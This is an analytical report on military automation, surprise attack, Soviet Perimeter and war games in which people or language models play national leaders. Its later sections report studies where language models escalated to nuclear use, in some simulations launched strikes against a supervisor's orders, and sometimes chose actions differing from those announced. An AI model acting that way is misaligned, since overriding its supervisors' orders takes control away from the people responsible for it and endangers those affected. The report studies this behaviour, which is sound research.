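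People were an imperfect safeguard in the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's authorisation, killing its pilot. Four days earlier, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had decided that if this happened, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. That decision was in effect a response rule, but Kennedy chose not to follow it.

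## Whether automation encourages or deters a sudden strike

A response rule takes effect only after an event, such as a false alarm or the loss of a drone. A government may also attack when nothing has happened, because it expects an attack and thinks it would lose less by striking first than by waiting. Automated defences can deter a sudden strike by making it less likely to succeed, but they can also encourage one because their sensors and data links are tempting targets.

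### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides that both prefer peace can frighten each other into war. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

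Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side takes the other's fear into account. He asked whether this could happen to two players who calculate rationally and understand their predicament.

Some arithmetic, much cruder than Schelling's own models, shows how the multiplier could work. Suppose each side sees a 12 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. A frightened opponent is more dangerous, so each side then adds half of the chance that it thinks the other assigns to an attack. The estimate rises to 18 per cent, then to 21, and settles at 24:

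final estimate = initial estimate ÷ (1 − share of the other's fear that each side adds)

If each side added three quarters of the other's fear instead of half, the estimate would settle at 48 per cent, even though neither side had become more hostile.

### When striking first looks cheaper than waiting

A government still has to decide whether the chance of attack is high enough to justify striking first. In a simple model, striking first costs c, being struck first costs d, and continued peace costs nothing. If p is the chance of an attack, waiting costs p × d on average. Striking first is therefore cheaper when:

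p > c ÷ d

The table shows how a country's own defences change this threshold. The costs are in arbitrary units.

| Country's defences | Cost of striking first (c) | Cost of being struck first (d) | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Defences that survive a first blow | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| A network that one blow can blind | 40 | 200 | 20% |

At an estimated risk of 24 per cent, a government would wait if it had ordinary defences but strike if a single attack could blind its network.

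A fragile network also reduces what the opponent would lose by striking first. If the opponent's c falls from 40 to 20 while its d stays at 100, its threshold drops to 20 per cent too. One country's weak data links could therefore make both countries more ready to attack. Robust defences have the opposite effect, and if they raise the opponent's c above its d, a first strike is not worthwhile however much the opponent fears an attack.

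The model leaves out a great deal, including the territory or influence that a leader may slowly lose during peace. If continued peace meant a loss of 20 units, the threshold in the first row would fall from 40 to 25 per cent. Governments also have more than two choices, since they can disperse aircraft, call allies or telephone the other side. Nobody can measure c, d or p precisely, and some leaders would refuse to start a war whatever the values were.

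The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. NATO could hardly agree on a surprise attack against Russia, because many governments would have to approve it and some would object. The slow decisions that worry EFDI's planners should therefore reassure Moscow. Weapons that can fire under standing permission reduce that reassurance, even if NATO intends them only for defence.

### How automation could deter a quick land grab

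A government may strike suddenly out of fear, but it may also do so to take a piece of its neighbour's territory. In that case it will mainly consider whether it can seize the land and keep it, and automation can make both harder.

Surveillance makes it hard to prepare an attack in secret. Rosenberg told Manea that this lesson from Ukraine had influenced EFDI the most. Russia might still disguise an invasion force as an exercise, as it did before 2022, but would find it harder to surprise defenders whose weapons were already in place.

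Having large numbers of weapons also helps deter a sudden strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that limits on missile numbers could make a surprise attack easier. Suppose a country wants 100 missiles to survive a first strike, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to leave only 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800, or two for each target. If it has 800, the attacker needs about 2,400, or three for each target.

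The same reasoning favours hundreds of cheap launchers over a few expensive ones, provided that the attacker has to destroy each launcher separately. If all 800 depend on one command post or radio link, the attacker may be able to disable them with a single successful strike.

Automation could also make a defender's threat to fight more believable, because weapons already authorized to fire would not need distant allies to agree first.

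Allied soldiers have traditionally provided this assurance. During the Cold War the American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin were too small to stop a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have drawn their governments into the war. Drones are a weaker guarantee because governments have reacted much more calmly to losing machines than to losing soldiers. A country that replaced its allies' soldiers with uncrewed systems might give up the older guarantee, but EFDI retains it by keeping NATO's multinational brigades near the border.

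Denial also depends on how the attacker views its losses. Rosenberg warned that Western planners often assume Russia will give up after losing a certain share of its forces, although its conduct in Ukraine suggests otherwise. He thinks EFDI's real deterrent value comes from NATO's ability to manoeuvre and threaten something Russia values. He compared it to AirLand Battle, an American doctrine of the 1980s for striking Soviet reinforcements far behind the front.

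This makes EFDI a stronger deterrent to a land grab, but it may also increase Russian fears of a surprise attack, because the same long-range drones would be useful for starting a war.

### Why sensors and data links invite attack

An attacker facing a large automated defence would want to disable its network before fighting its weapons. The attacker would probably first target radars, command posts, data centres and radio links. Many of these have few people near them, and jamming or a cyberattack might kill nobody, so the attacker could hope to gain a large advantage without provoking much anger.

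The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied how experienced officials choose such targets. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green State, an invented nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. One group knew how advanced Purple's military AI was and the other did not. The organisers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round.

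When fighting began, players chose which part of Purple's network to attack: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. Those who knew about Purple's AI tended to target the systems that processed data and supported decisions, hoping to slow Purple down and give people time to respond. But they were wary of hitting data centres, which often stand next to power and telecommunications facilities that civilians need. Players who didn't know about the AI tended to target Purple's weapons.

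These differences in targets and the differences in how the groups rated the nuclear risk were not statistically significant. But after Purple launched widespread conventional attacks, the group that was unsure about Purple's AI responded with significantly stronger conventional strikes. This suggests that secrecy about automation could lead a rival to strike harder, but the evidence is tentative because there were only 29 players, few of them from outside the United States.

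Some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications would make its software more dangerous, because the software would be working with old information. Commanders therefore have good political reasons not to blind an automated opponent, even though doing so makes military sense.

A network's design affects how tempting it is to attack. Because EFDI's members would store their data separately, Russia would have no single store to destroy, but it could still attack the links between members. The Chinese island-defence proposal would avoid a single weak point by spreading tasks among many drones. China's existing radars and antennas on the Spratly reefs are easier targets because they are fixed and commercial satellite images show their locations.

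Letting weapons keep fighting without a communications link would make a network much less worth attacking, but it would sacrifice human control. In the threshold model, this independence lowers d and makes a first strike less attractive. The model omits the risk that an isolated drone attacks something its commanders would have spared.

### How a conventional strike could look like a nuclear one

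Some of the most valuable conventional targets in both regions are close to nuclear forces or part of them. An attack on these targets could give the other side reason to fear that it was about to lose its nuclear weapons.

Kaliningrad is the clearest case on the eastern flank. Russia keeps Iskander missiles there, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads to targets up to about 500 kilometres away. NATO would have strong reasons to destroy them early in a war, before they could hit airfields and ports. A sensor can identify an Iskander launcher, but usually not the kind of warhead its missile carries. Satellite images from 2018 showed Russia renovating what appeared to be a nuclear storage site in Kaliningrad, though there is no public confirmation that it holds warheads.

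NATO might attack Russia's air defences only so that its aircraft could reach the Baltic states, but the strike would also expose the Iskanders. Russia also has a Voronezh radar near Pionersky, in Kaliningrad, to detect ballistic missiles. If NATO destroyed it while attacking nearby air-defence radars, Russian commanders would lose some of their warning of a nuclear attack when they had most reason to fear one.

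Russia might then move its surviving launchers out of their bases to protect them. NATO's sensors would detect the movement, and analysts would have to judge whether the crews were hiding or preparing to fire. If NATO attacked the launchers as a precaution, Russia would have even more reason to fire the rest before losing them.

Russia's nuclear doctrine gives NATO reason to take this seriously. The version that President Putin approved in November 2024 allows for nuclear use after an attack on military sites that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or after reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The plan to saturate Kaliningrad's defences with cheap drones could fit the second condition. But the doctrine only describes when Russia might consider using nuclear weapons, and it is partly meant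 to frighten opponents.

Experience in Ukraine also suggests that escalation is far from inevitable. Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and damaged long-range bombers at several air bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This offers NATO only limited reassurance, because the United States, Britain and France could follow a conventional strike with a nuclear one, while Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

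In the South China Sea, the risk depends on which Chinese forces come under attack. The anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles that American intelligence reported on the Spratly reefs are conventional, so destroying them would not directly reduce China's nuclear arsenal. Attacking launchers on the Chinese mainland is more dangerous because China's DF-26 missile, which can reach about 4,000 kilometres, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American commanders would want to destroy the missiles that threaten their ships, but might hit nuclear-armed ones by mistake.

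Sensors on the reefs may also matter to China's nuclear forces, because China bases missile submarines on Hainan, at the northern edge of the South China Sea. Chinese commanders could see the loss of radars and underwater microphones as the start of a hunt for those submarines. They might also suspect that uncrewed craft such as the Philippines' Tritons, which can carry submarine-hunting equipment, were there to help find the submarines.

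Horowitz doubts that drones and AI will soon make such a hunt reliable. Small underwater vehicles have little power and struggle to send data through water. Even Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would be hard to monitor without a very large number of sensors. Mobile missile launchers can drive away after a drone finds them and before a weapon arrives. He also notes that governments already plan for losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily cause nuclear deterrence to fail. But he makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a purely conventional attack could endanger their nuclear forces.

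*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. The paper is mainly about AI far more capable than today's, but its argument would apply equally to a Chinese officer who overestimated a Triton's capabilities.

### Horowitz on confidence and risky automation

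A country's fear for its nuclear forces may also affect how much it automates them. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability), the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways.

A country with many missiles at sea gains little from software that launches them automatically, because some would survive an attack while its leaders decided how to respond. It would still bear the full risk of an error. A country that expects to lose its leaders or most of its weapons in the first minutes of an attack has more to gain, so it may accept that risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could find automation tempting.

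Horowitz cites American caution about uncrewed nuclear weapons as an example of confidence. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he liked having a "man in the loop" on the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Putin described in 2018. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's sense of conventional inferiority, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

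Russia doesn't easily fit the thesis, however, because its submarines and mobile missiles already give it one of the world's strongest capacities to retaliate. The thesis can still hold if Russian leaders feel less secure than they should with such an arsenal, but outsiders can't measure that feeling independently. If analysts infer insecurity from an interest in automation, using that insecurity to explain the interest is circular.

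Horowitz offers another explanation that is hard to separate from this one. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer people between their order and a launch. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour could reflect fear of disobedience as much as fear of an enemy's first strike. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his argument yet.

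If he is right, a country can make its rival's automation more dangerous by threatening the rival's nuclear forces, even with conventional weapons. His thesis also implies, as he mentions in a footnote, that larger arsenals might reduce the need for risky uses of AI, which is uncomfortable for arms control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say that China is on course to increase its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. That growth could make Chinese leaders less tempted by automatic launch but could also alarm the United States and India.

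### A survey experiment on automated nuclear threats

Joshua Schwartz, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz also examined a more aggressive reason a government might automate nuclear launches, which is to frighten other countries into giving way.

It is usually hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a threat convincing in the same way, since a computer does not consider whether an attack is suicidal unless somebody has programmed it to.

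The full study, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), tested this idea on British citizens and members of parliament. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin controls the launch, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

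In the first survey, in September 2023, the automated version included a statement that a computer would make the final decision. The second survey, in February 2024, left that statement out because someone might be able to override a real system. Each citizen saw only one version of the threat, but the MPs, surveyed in October 2024, saw both in random order because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

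| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey (800 people) | Second public survey (about 1,060 people) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing Putin's red line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
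| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. The August 2026 article reports an increase of more than 13 points in the public's belief in the threat, slightly above the first survey's figure. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

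Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that they could more easily explain a retreat to voters if the threat was automatic and unprecedented. The study did not test either explanation.

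A real government would find it harder to make such a threat believable. Participants learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic system was on, but Russia would be very unlikely to show NATO its source code to prove it. If automated threats work, a government also has an incentive to pretend that it has automated its weapons, and its opponents would know this. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a reasonable suspicion might make some leaders hesitate. That is plausible, but their survey did not vary how certain participants were that the system existed.

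The scenario becomes more dangerous if NATO has an automated defence too. Missiles fired from an uncrewed zone in Estonia could cross Putin's red line within minutes, before the British parliament had debated whether to back down. Each side would have given up its ability to back down without being able to prove this to the other. An automatic reply deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it in time, but it would be launched even if they didn't.

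This is the strongest reason for leaders to keep some choice in their response rules. They can make a conventional defence credible by authorising it to destroy forces that have crossed the border, and still decide later whether to strike Russian territory. Schwartz and Horowitz consider autonomy in conventional drones much less dangerous than automatic nuclear launch, because the drones are much less destructive. This holds as long as the drones are not attacking nuclear forces.

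### What is known about the Soviet Perimeter system

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer to automatic nuclear launch than any other country. Its system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership in Moscow.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who confirmed important details. Bruce Blair was a researcher at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. By his account, the system operated in five steps:

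1. The Soviet general staff activated it in a crisis by sending a radio station part of the codes needed to unlock nuclear missiles.
2. Equipment at the station checked whether it had lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons were exploding nearby.
3. If both had happened, the station sent a launch order to special rockets that carried radio transmitters.
4. Those rockets launched themselves and flew over the country's missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
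5. Nuclear missiles that received the signal launched without any action by their crews.

Blair reported that the Soviets had tested part of this chain on 13 November 1984. A rocket from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

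Accounts differ on how much the system depended on people. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures at the radio station and that everything else was automatic. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, said it "wasn't fully automatic" and called the officers in its bunker a "human firewall". In his account, the officers had criteria to apply before releasing the rockets.

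The two descriptions may refer to the same people, but Hoffman reported that experts disagreed about what those people would have done. Some expected the officers to follow their orders without hesitation, while others thought they would have deliberated before starting a nuclear war. No test could settle this, because officers in an exercise know that the missiles are not aimed at anyone.

Horowitz notes that experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was still modernising it and keeping it on alert. More than 30 years later, Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

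Hoffman argues that the Soviets built Perimeter to relieve pressure on their ageing leaders, not to deter the United States. If a leader knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait to see whether a warning was real. In the threshold model, Perimeter would have reduced the disadvantage of being struck first and so made a hasty launch less attractive. Soviet secrecy about the system fits this explanation, since Perimeter could not have deterred Washington without Washington knowing about it. Perimeter is therefore a poor precedent for the open threats in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey.

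The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders by relying more on people. Blair reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation under similar conditions, including lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

CSIS warns that an attack on a rival's command network could set off a system like Perimeter. Cutting communications would meet one of the conditions Blair described, but the original design had some protection because it also required nuclear explosions, which a conventional or cyber attack alone would not produce. An automatic system like the one in the Estonian scenario would not have this protection, because a conventional missile launch would be enough to trigger it.

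## What war games with people and AI models have found

No two countries have yet fought with automated response systems on both sides, so researchers use war games to explore how such a fight might unfold. In some games, people command imaginary autonomous machines, such as ships. In others, AI language models play the national leaders. Some games of each type have ended in serious fighting, but the two types test different things.

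### RAND's game about thinking machines

The most relevant game comes from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, discussed the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

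The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, summarised the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders. The carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched.
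3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, which caused the first deaths.
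7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

Before the submarine sank, the two sides had destroyed only machines. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But after the first deaths, she said, "It was a different game." This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people react more calmly to losing drones than to losing crews. The game also suggests that attacks on machines can lead to deaths that end this calm, because China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft drew in the forces that killed a crew.

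RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The moves in the Japanese summary point more clearly to misunderstanding than to speed. The Americans could not work out what a lone destroyer was supposed to achieve, and the Chinese side may have seen an attack on machines as a small step. The side that had mostly kept people in charge made the decision to sink the submarine.

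Besides speed, RAND's explanation considers whether people or machines made the decisions and which were exposed to attack. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and exposed machines to attack, which made mistakes less harmful. China left more decisions to AI but still had crews on its vessels, so a decision that nobody fully understood could put lives at risk. The more cautious arrangement also left Japan and the United States reacting for much of the game while China chose when to escalate. NATO would face the same trade-off under EFDI, which would put machines at the front and, according to Lowin, leave lethal decisions to people.

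One game can't confirm this explanation. China differed from its opponents in how it made decisions, how many crews it exposed and what it was trying to achieve, and any of these could have caused the escalation. Other players might have ended the blockade by telephone. The AI was also imaginary, so its behaviour reflected what people in 2020 expected such systems to do. The game therefore shows one way automation could widen a clash, but not how likely that is.

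Players in RAND's war game changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, as those playing Japan and the United States did near the Senkakus. Such a signal works only if a side announces the setting and its opponent believes it. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

### The Hoover Institution's games

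The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has asked players directly how much autonomy they would allow. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a game he joined in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington. They played senior Chinese military officials during a crisis over Taiwan. A naval commander asked for permission to turn on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all Chinese ships in the region and fire at threats. The hub had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests.

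Every group kept a human in the loop throughout the worsening crisis. The hub fired on an American ship anyway because the organisers had scripted a malfunction, so the incident is not evidence about how reliable such a system would be. The game does offer some evidence about the players' preferences, though they were Americans imagining how Chinese officials would think.

RAND's players were willing to make their missile defences fully autonomous. The two choices are compatible, because a ship's missile defence may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas the Hoover system would have chosen responses for a whole fleet. People may accept automation for a narrow defensive task and refuse it for a broad one, but neither game tested that directly.

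In 2024 Hoover researchers and their colleagues published a comparison of language models with 214 national security experts, who played a war game in teams. The teams advised the American side in a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended how to use a new autonomous weapon, including whether to let it fire automatically. In the script, the president then chose automatic fire, and the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then recommended a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to invasion. OpenAI's language models played simulated teams in the same scenario.

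The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed. The models were also poor substitutes for particular kinds of people. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers told them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths".

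This comparison is the best evidence that language models may escalate more readily than experts, because both faced the same situation. The studies that put newer models in charge of countries had no human players for comparison.

### Language models as national leaders

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the first widely cited study of this kind in 2024. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model usable as an assistant. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences.

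*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons, sometimes suddenly. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reported that the most aggressive and least predictable model was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. The worst result in the study is therefore the least relevant to military use, because an armed force would be more likely to buy a model that had received this training.

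These models are now several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play each other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, with 329 turns in total, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. In each game, the players led two nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War.

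In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, based on the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more drastic one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

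The table shows how often each model went at least as far as each step.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are imprecise because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule intensified choices that were already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

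*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This is higher than any figure in the table because either player could be the first to use the weapons.

No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats in these games led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, whereas automated threats made some of Schwartz and Horowitz's British participants more willing to back down.

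Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from other features of those scenarios.

These deadlines marked the point at which a defeat would become final, as it does after a fait accompli. The result is therefore some evidence that a language model may recommend desperate measures to a side that is about to lose. It is not evidence that a shorter warning makes a model reckless, because the models did not have to answer any faster.

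The models could also misjudge an opponent whose behaviour suddenly changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then chose a broad nuclear campaign. Gemini had just predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. An AI adviser on the eastern flank could make a similar mistake after months of harmless drone incursions.

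### Three games that mostly avoided war

Dustin League and William Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their war game involved Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. After reading Rivera and Payne, they expected AI players to escalate, but in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) they report that their first runs ended without a war.

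| Version | What the researchers changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing; both sides set their own aims | Both sides avoided war, with some nuclear demonstrations |
| Second | Red received new tactical nuclear weapons | Both sides avoided war, without demonstrations |
| Third | Red received an explicit aim, to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons were used |

Giving Red an aim apparently started a war, whereas giving it more weapons did not. League and Dawson suggest that much of the escalation in earlier studies may be due to how the games were designed rather than a built-in tendency of the models.

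League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could have produced the pattern. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players could write their own moves and, at first, had no set aim. They say they don't know which difference mattered. The third version does suggest that models can reach nuclear war without being given a list that includes it.

They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, changing only the aims and the way players choose moves, to tell the explanations apart. Until somebody does this, their result gives reason to doubt that models always escalate but doesn't overturn Payne's result.

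Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI ran a much larger but simpler test. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, each answered 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In about half of the 151 underlying scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. It could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

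The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of these answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers in a crisis and was the model most likely to choose no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

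### Why the results differ

Some of the difference between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues comes from how they counted. Payne asked whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, independently of the others, the chance that it would do so at least once would be:

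1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. The number of turns can therefore explain only part of the gap. The turns were also not really independent, because each escalation gave the opponent a reason to escalate further. A single question leaves out this process, which matters a great deal in a real crisis.

The rules for winning may also have affected the results. Payne's games all produced a winner, most by knockout, so a model that conceded territory to avoid a nuclear war would probably have lost. Government leaders might consider nuclear war much worse than losing the territory, so a model that played well by the rules could give them terrible advice.

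The list of options also affects the answers. Jensen and colleagues' list did not include consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information, all of which real leaders do. When they repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Most of the alternatives the models gave combined existing options or attached conditions to them.

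Small changes in wording can also affect how models respond. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Allies who use the same model in different languages may therefore get different advice.

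Panda and Reddie think the models' training texts are partly responsible. Books on nuclear strategy contain far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their officials' doubts usually stay private. This is plausible, but the models in League and Dawson's peaceful runs were presumably trained on the same texts, so the texts can't be the whole explanation.

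Payne suspects that training with human feedback produces odd patterns of escalation, and Panda and Reddie consider that suspicion reasonable. In Rivera's study, though, the model without that training behaved worst. The effect may depend on the model and how its developers trained it, but developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to check.

More runs would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct a bias that a model has in every run. League and Dawson found an example in a set of Napoleonic games where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been repeating history instead of responding to the game. A famous crisis such as Cuba in 1962 would be a poor test of the model's judgement, because its training data probably includes how the crisis ended.

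None of the players had anything real to lose. League and Dawson note that war games encourage people to act more than they would in reality, and this applies to RAND's players too. People can at least imagine what a war would do to their families and draw on their experience of command. A language model's caution depends entirely on its training and instructions. There has been no nuclear war between states, so experts can't compare the models' behavior with a real one.

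### Advice to commanders and automated weapons

The studies of language models are most relevant to AI that advises commanders. Developers are already integrating such models into the data network planned for EFDI. Two officers who ask a model the same question a minute apart may get different recommendations. League and Dawson's result also suggests that a model could give much more dangerous advice when asked how to settle a dispute on one's own terms than when asked what the options are.

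How much harm this could do depends on whether people follow the advice, which the games between models did not test. An officer might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear war as absurd, but automation bias would more likely affect less dramatic advice, such as moving missiles closer to the border. So far, researchers have measured the models' answers much more thoroughly than the decisions of the people who would use them.

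An automated weapon with a fixed response rule takes the same action every time it receives the same input. Unlike the AI models in Payne's games, it doesn't weigh a country's reputation or bargain with an opponent. The frequency of nuclear attacks in those games therefore can't be used to estimate how often a border defence system would launch interceptors by mistake.

RAND's game is more relevant to these weapons because it included uncrewed forces, different levels of autonomy and opponents who misunderstood each other, but it did not run two actual response rules against each other. The Center for a New American Security and Hoover ran another game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. Based on the findings, the center recommended that Washington lead on rules to prevent collisions and escalation, according to Breaking Defense.

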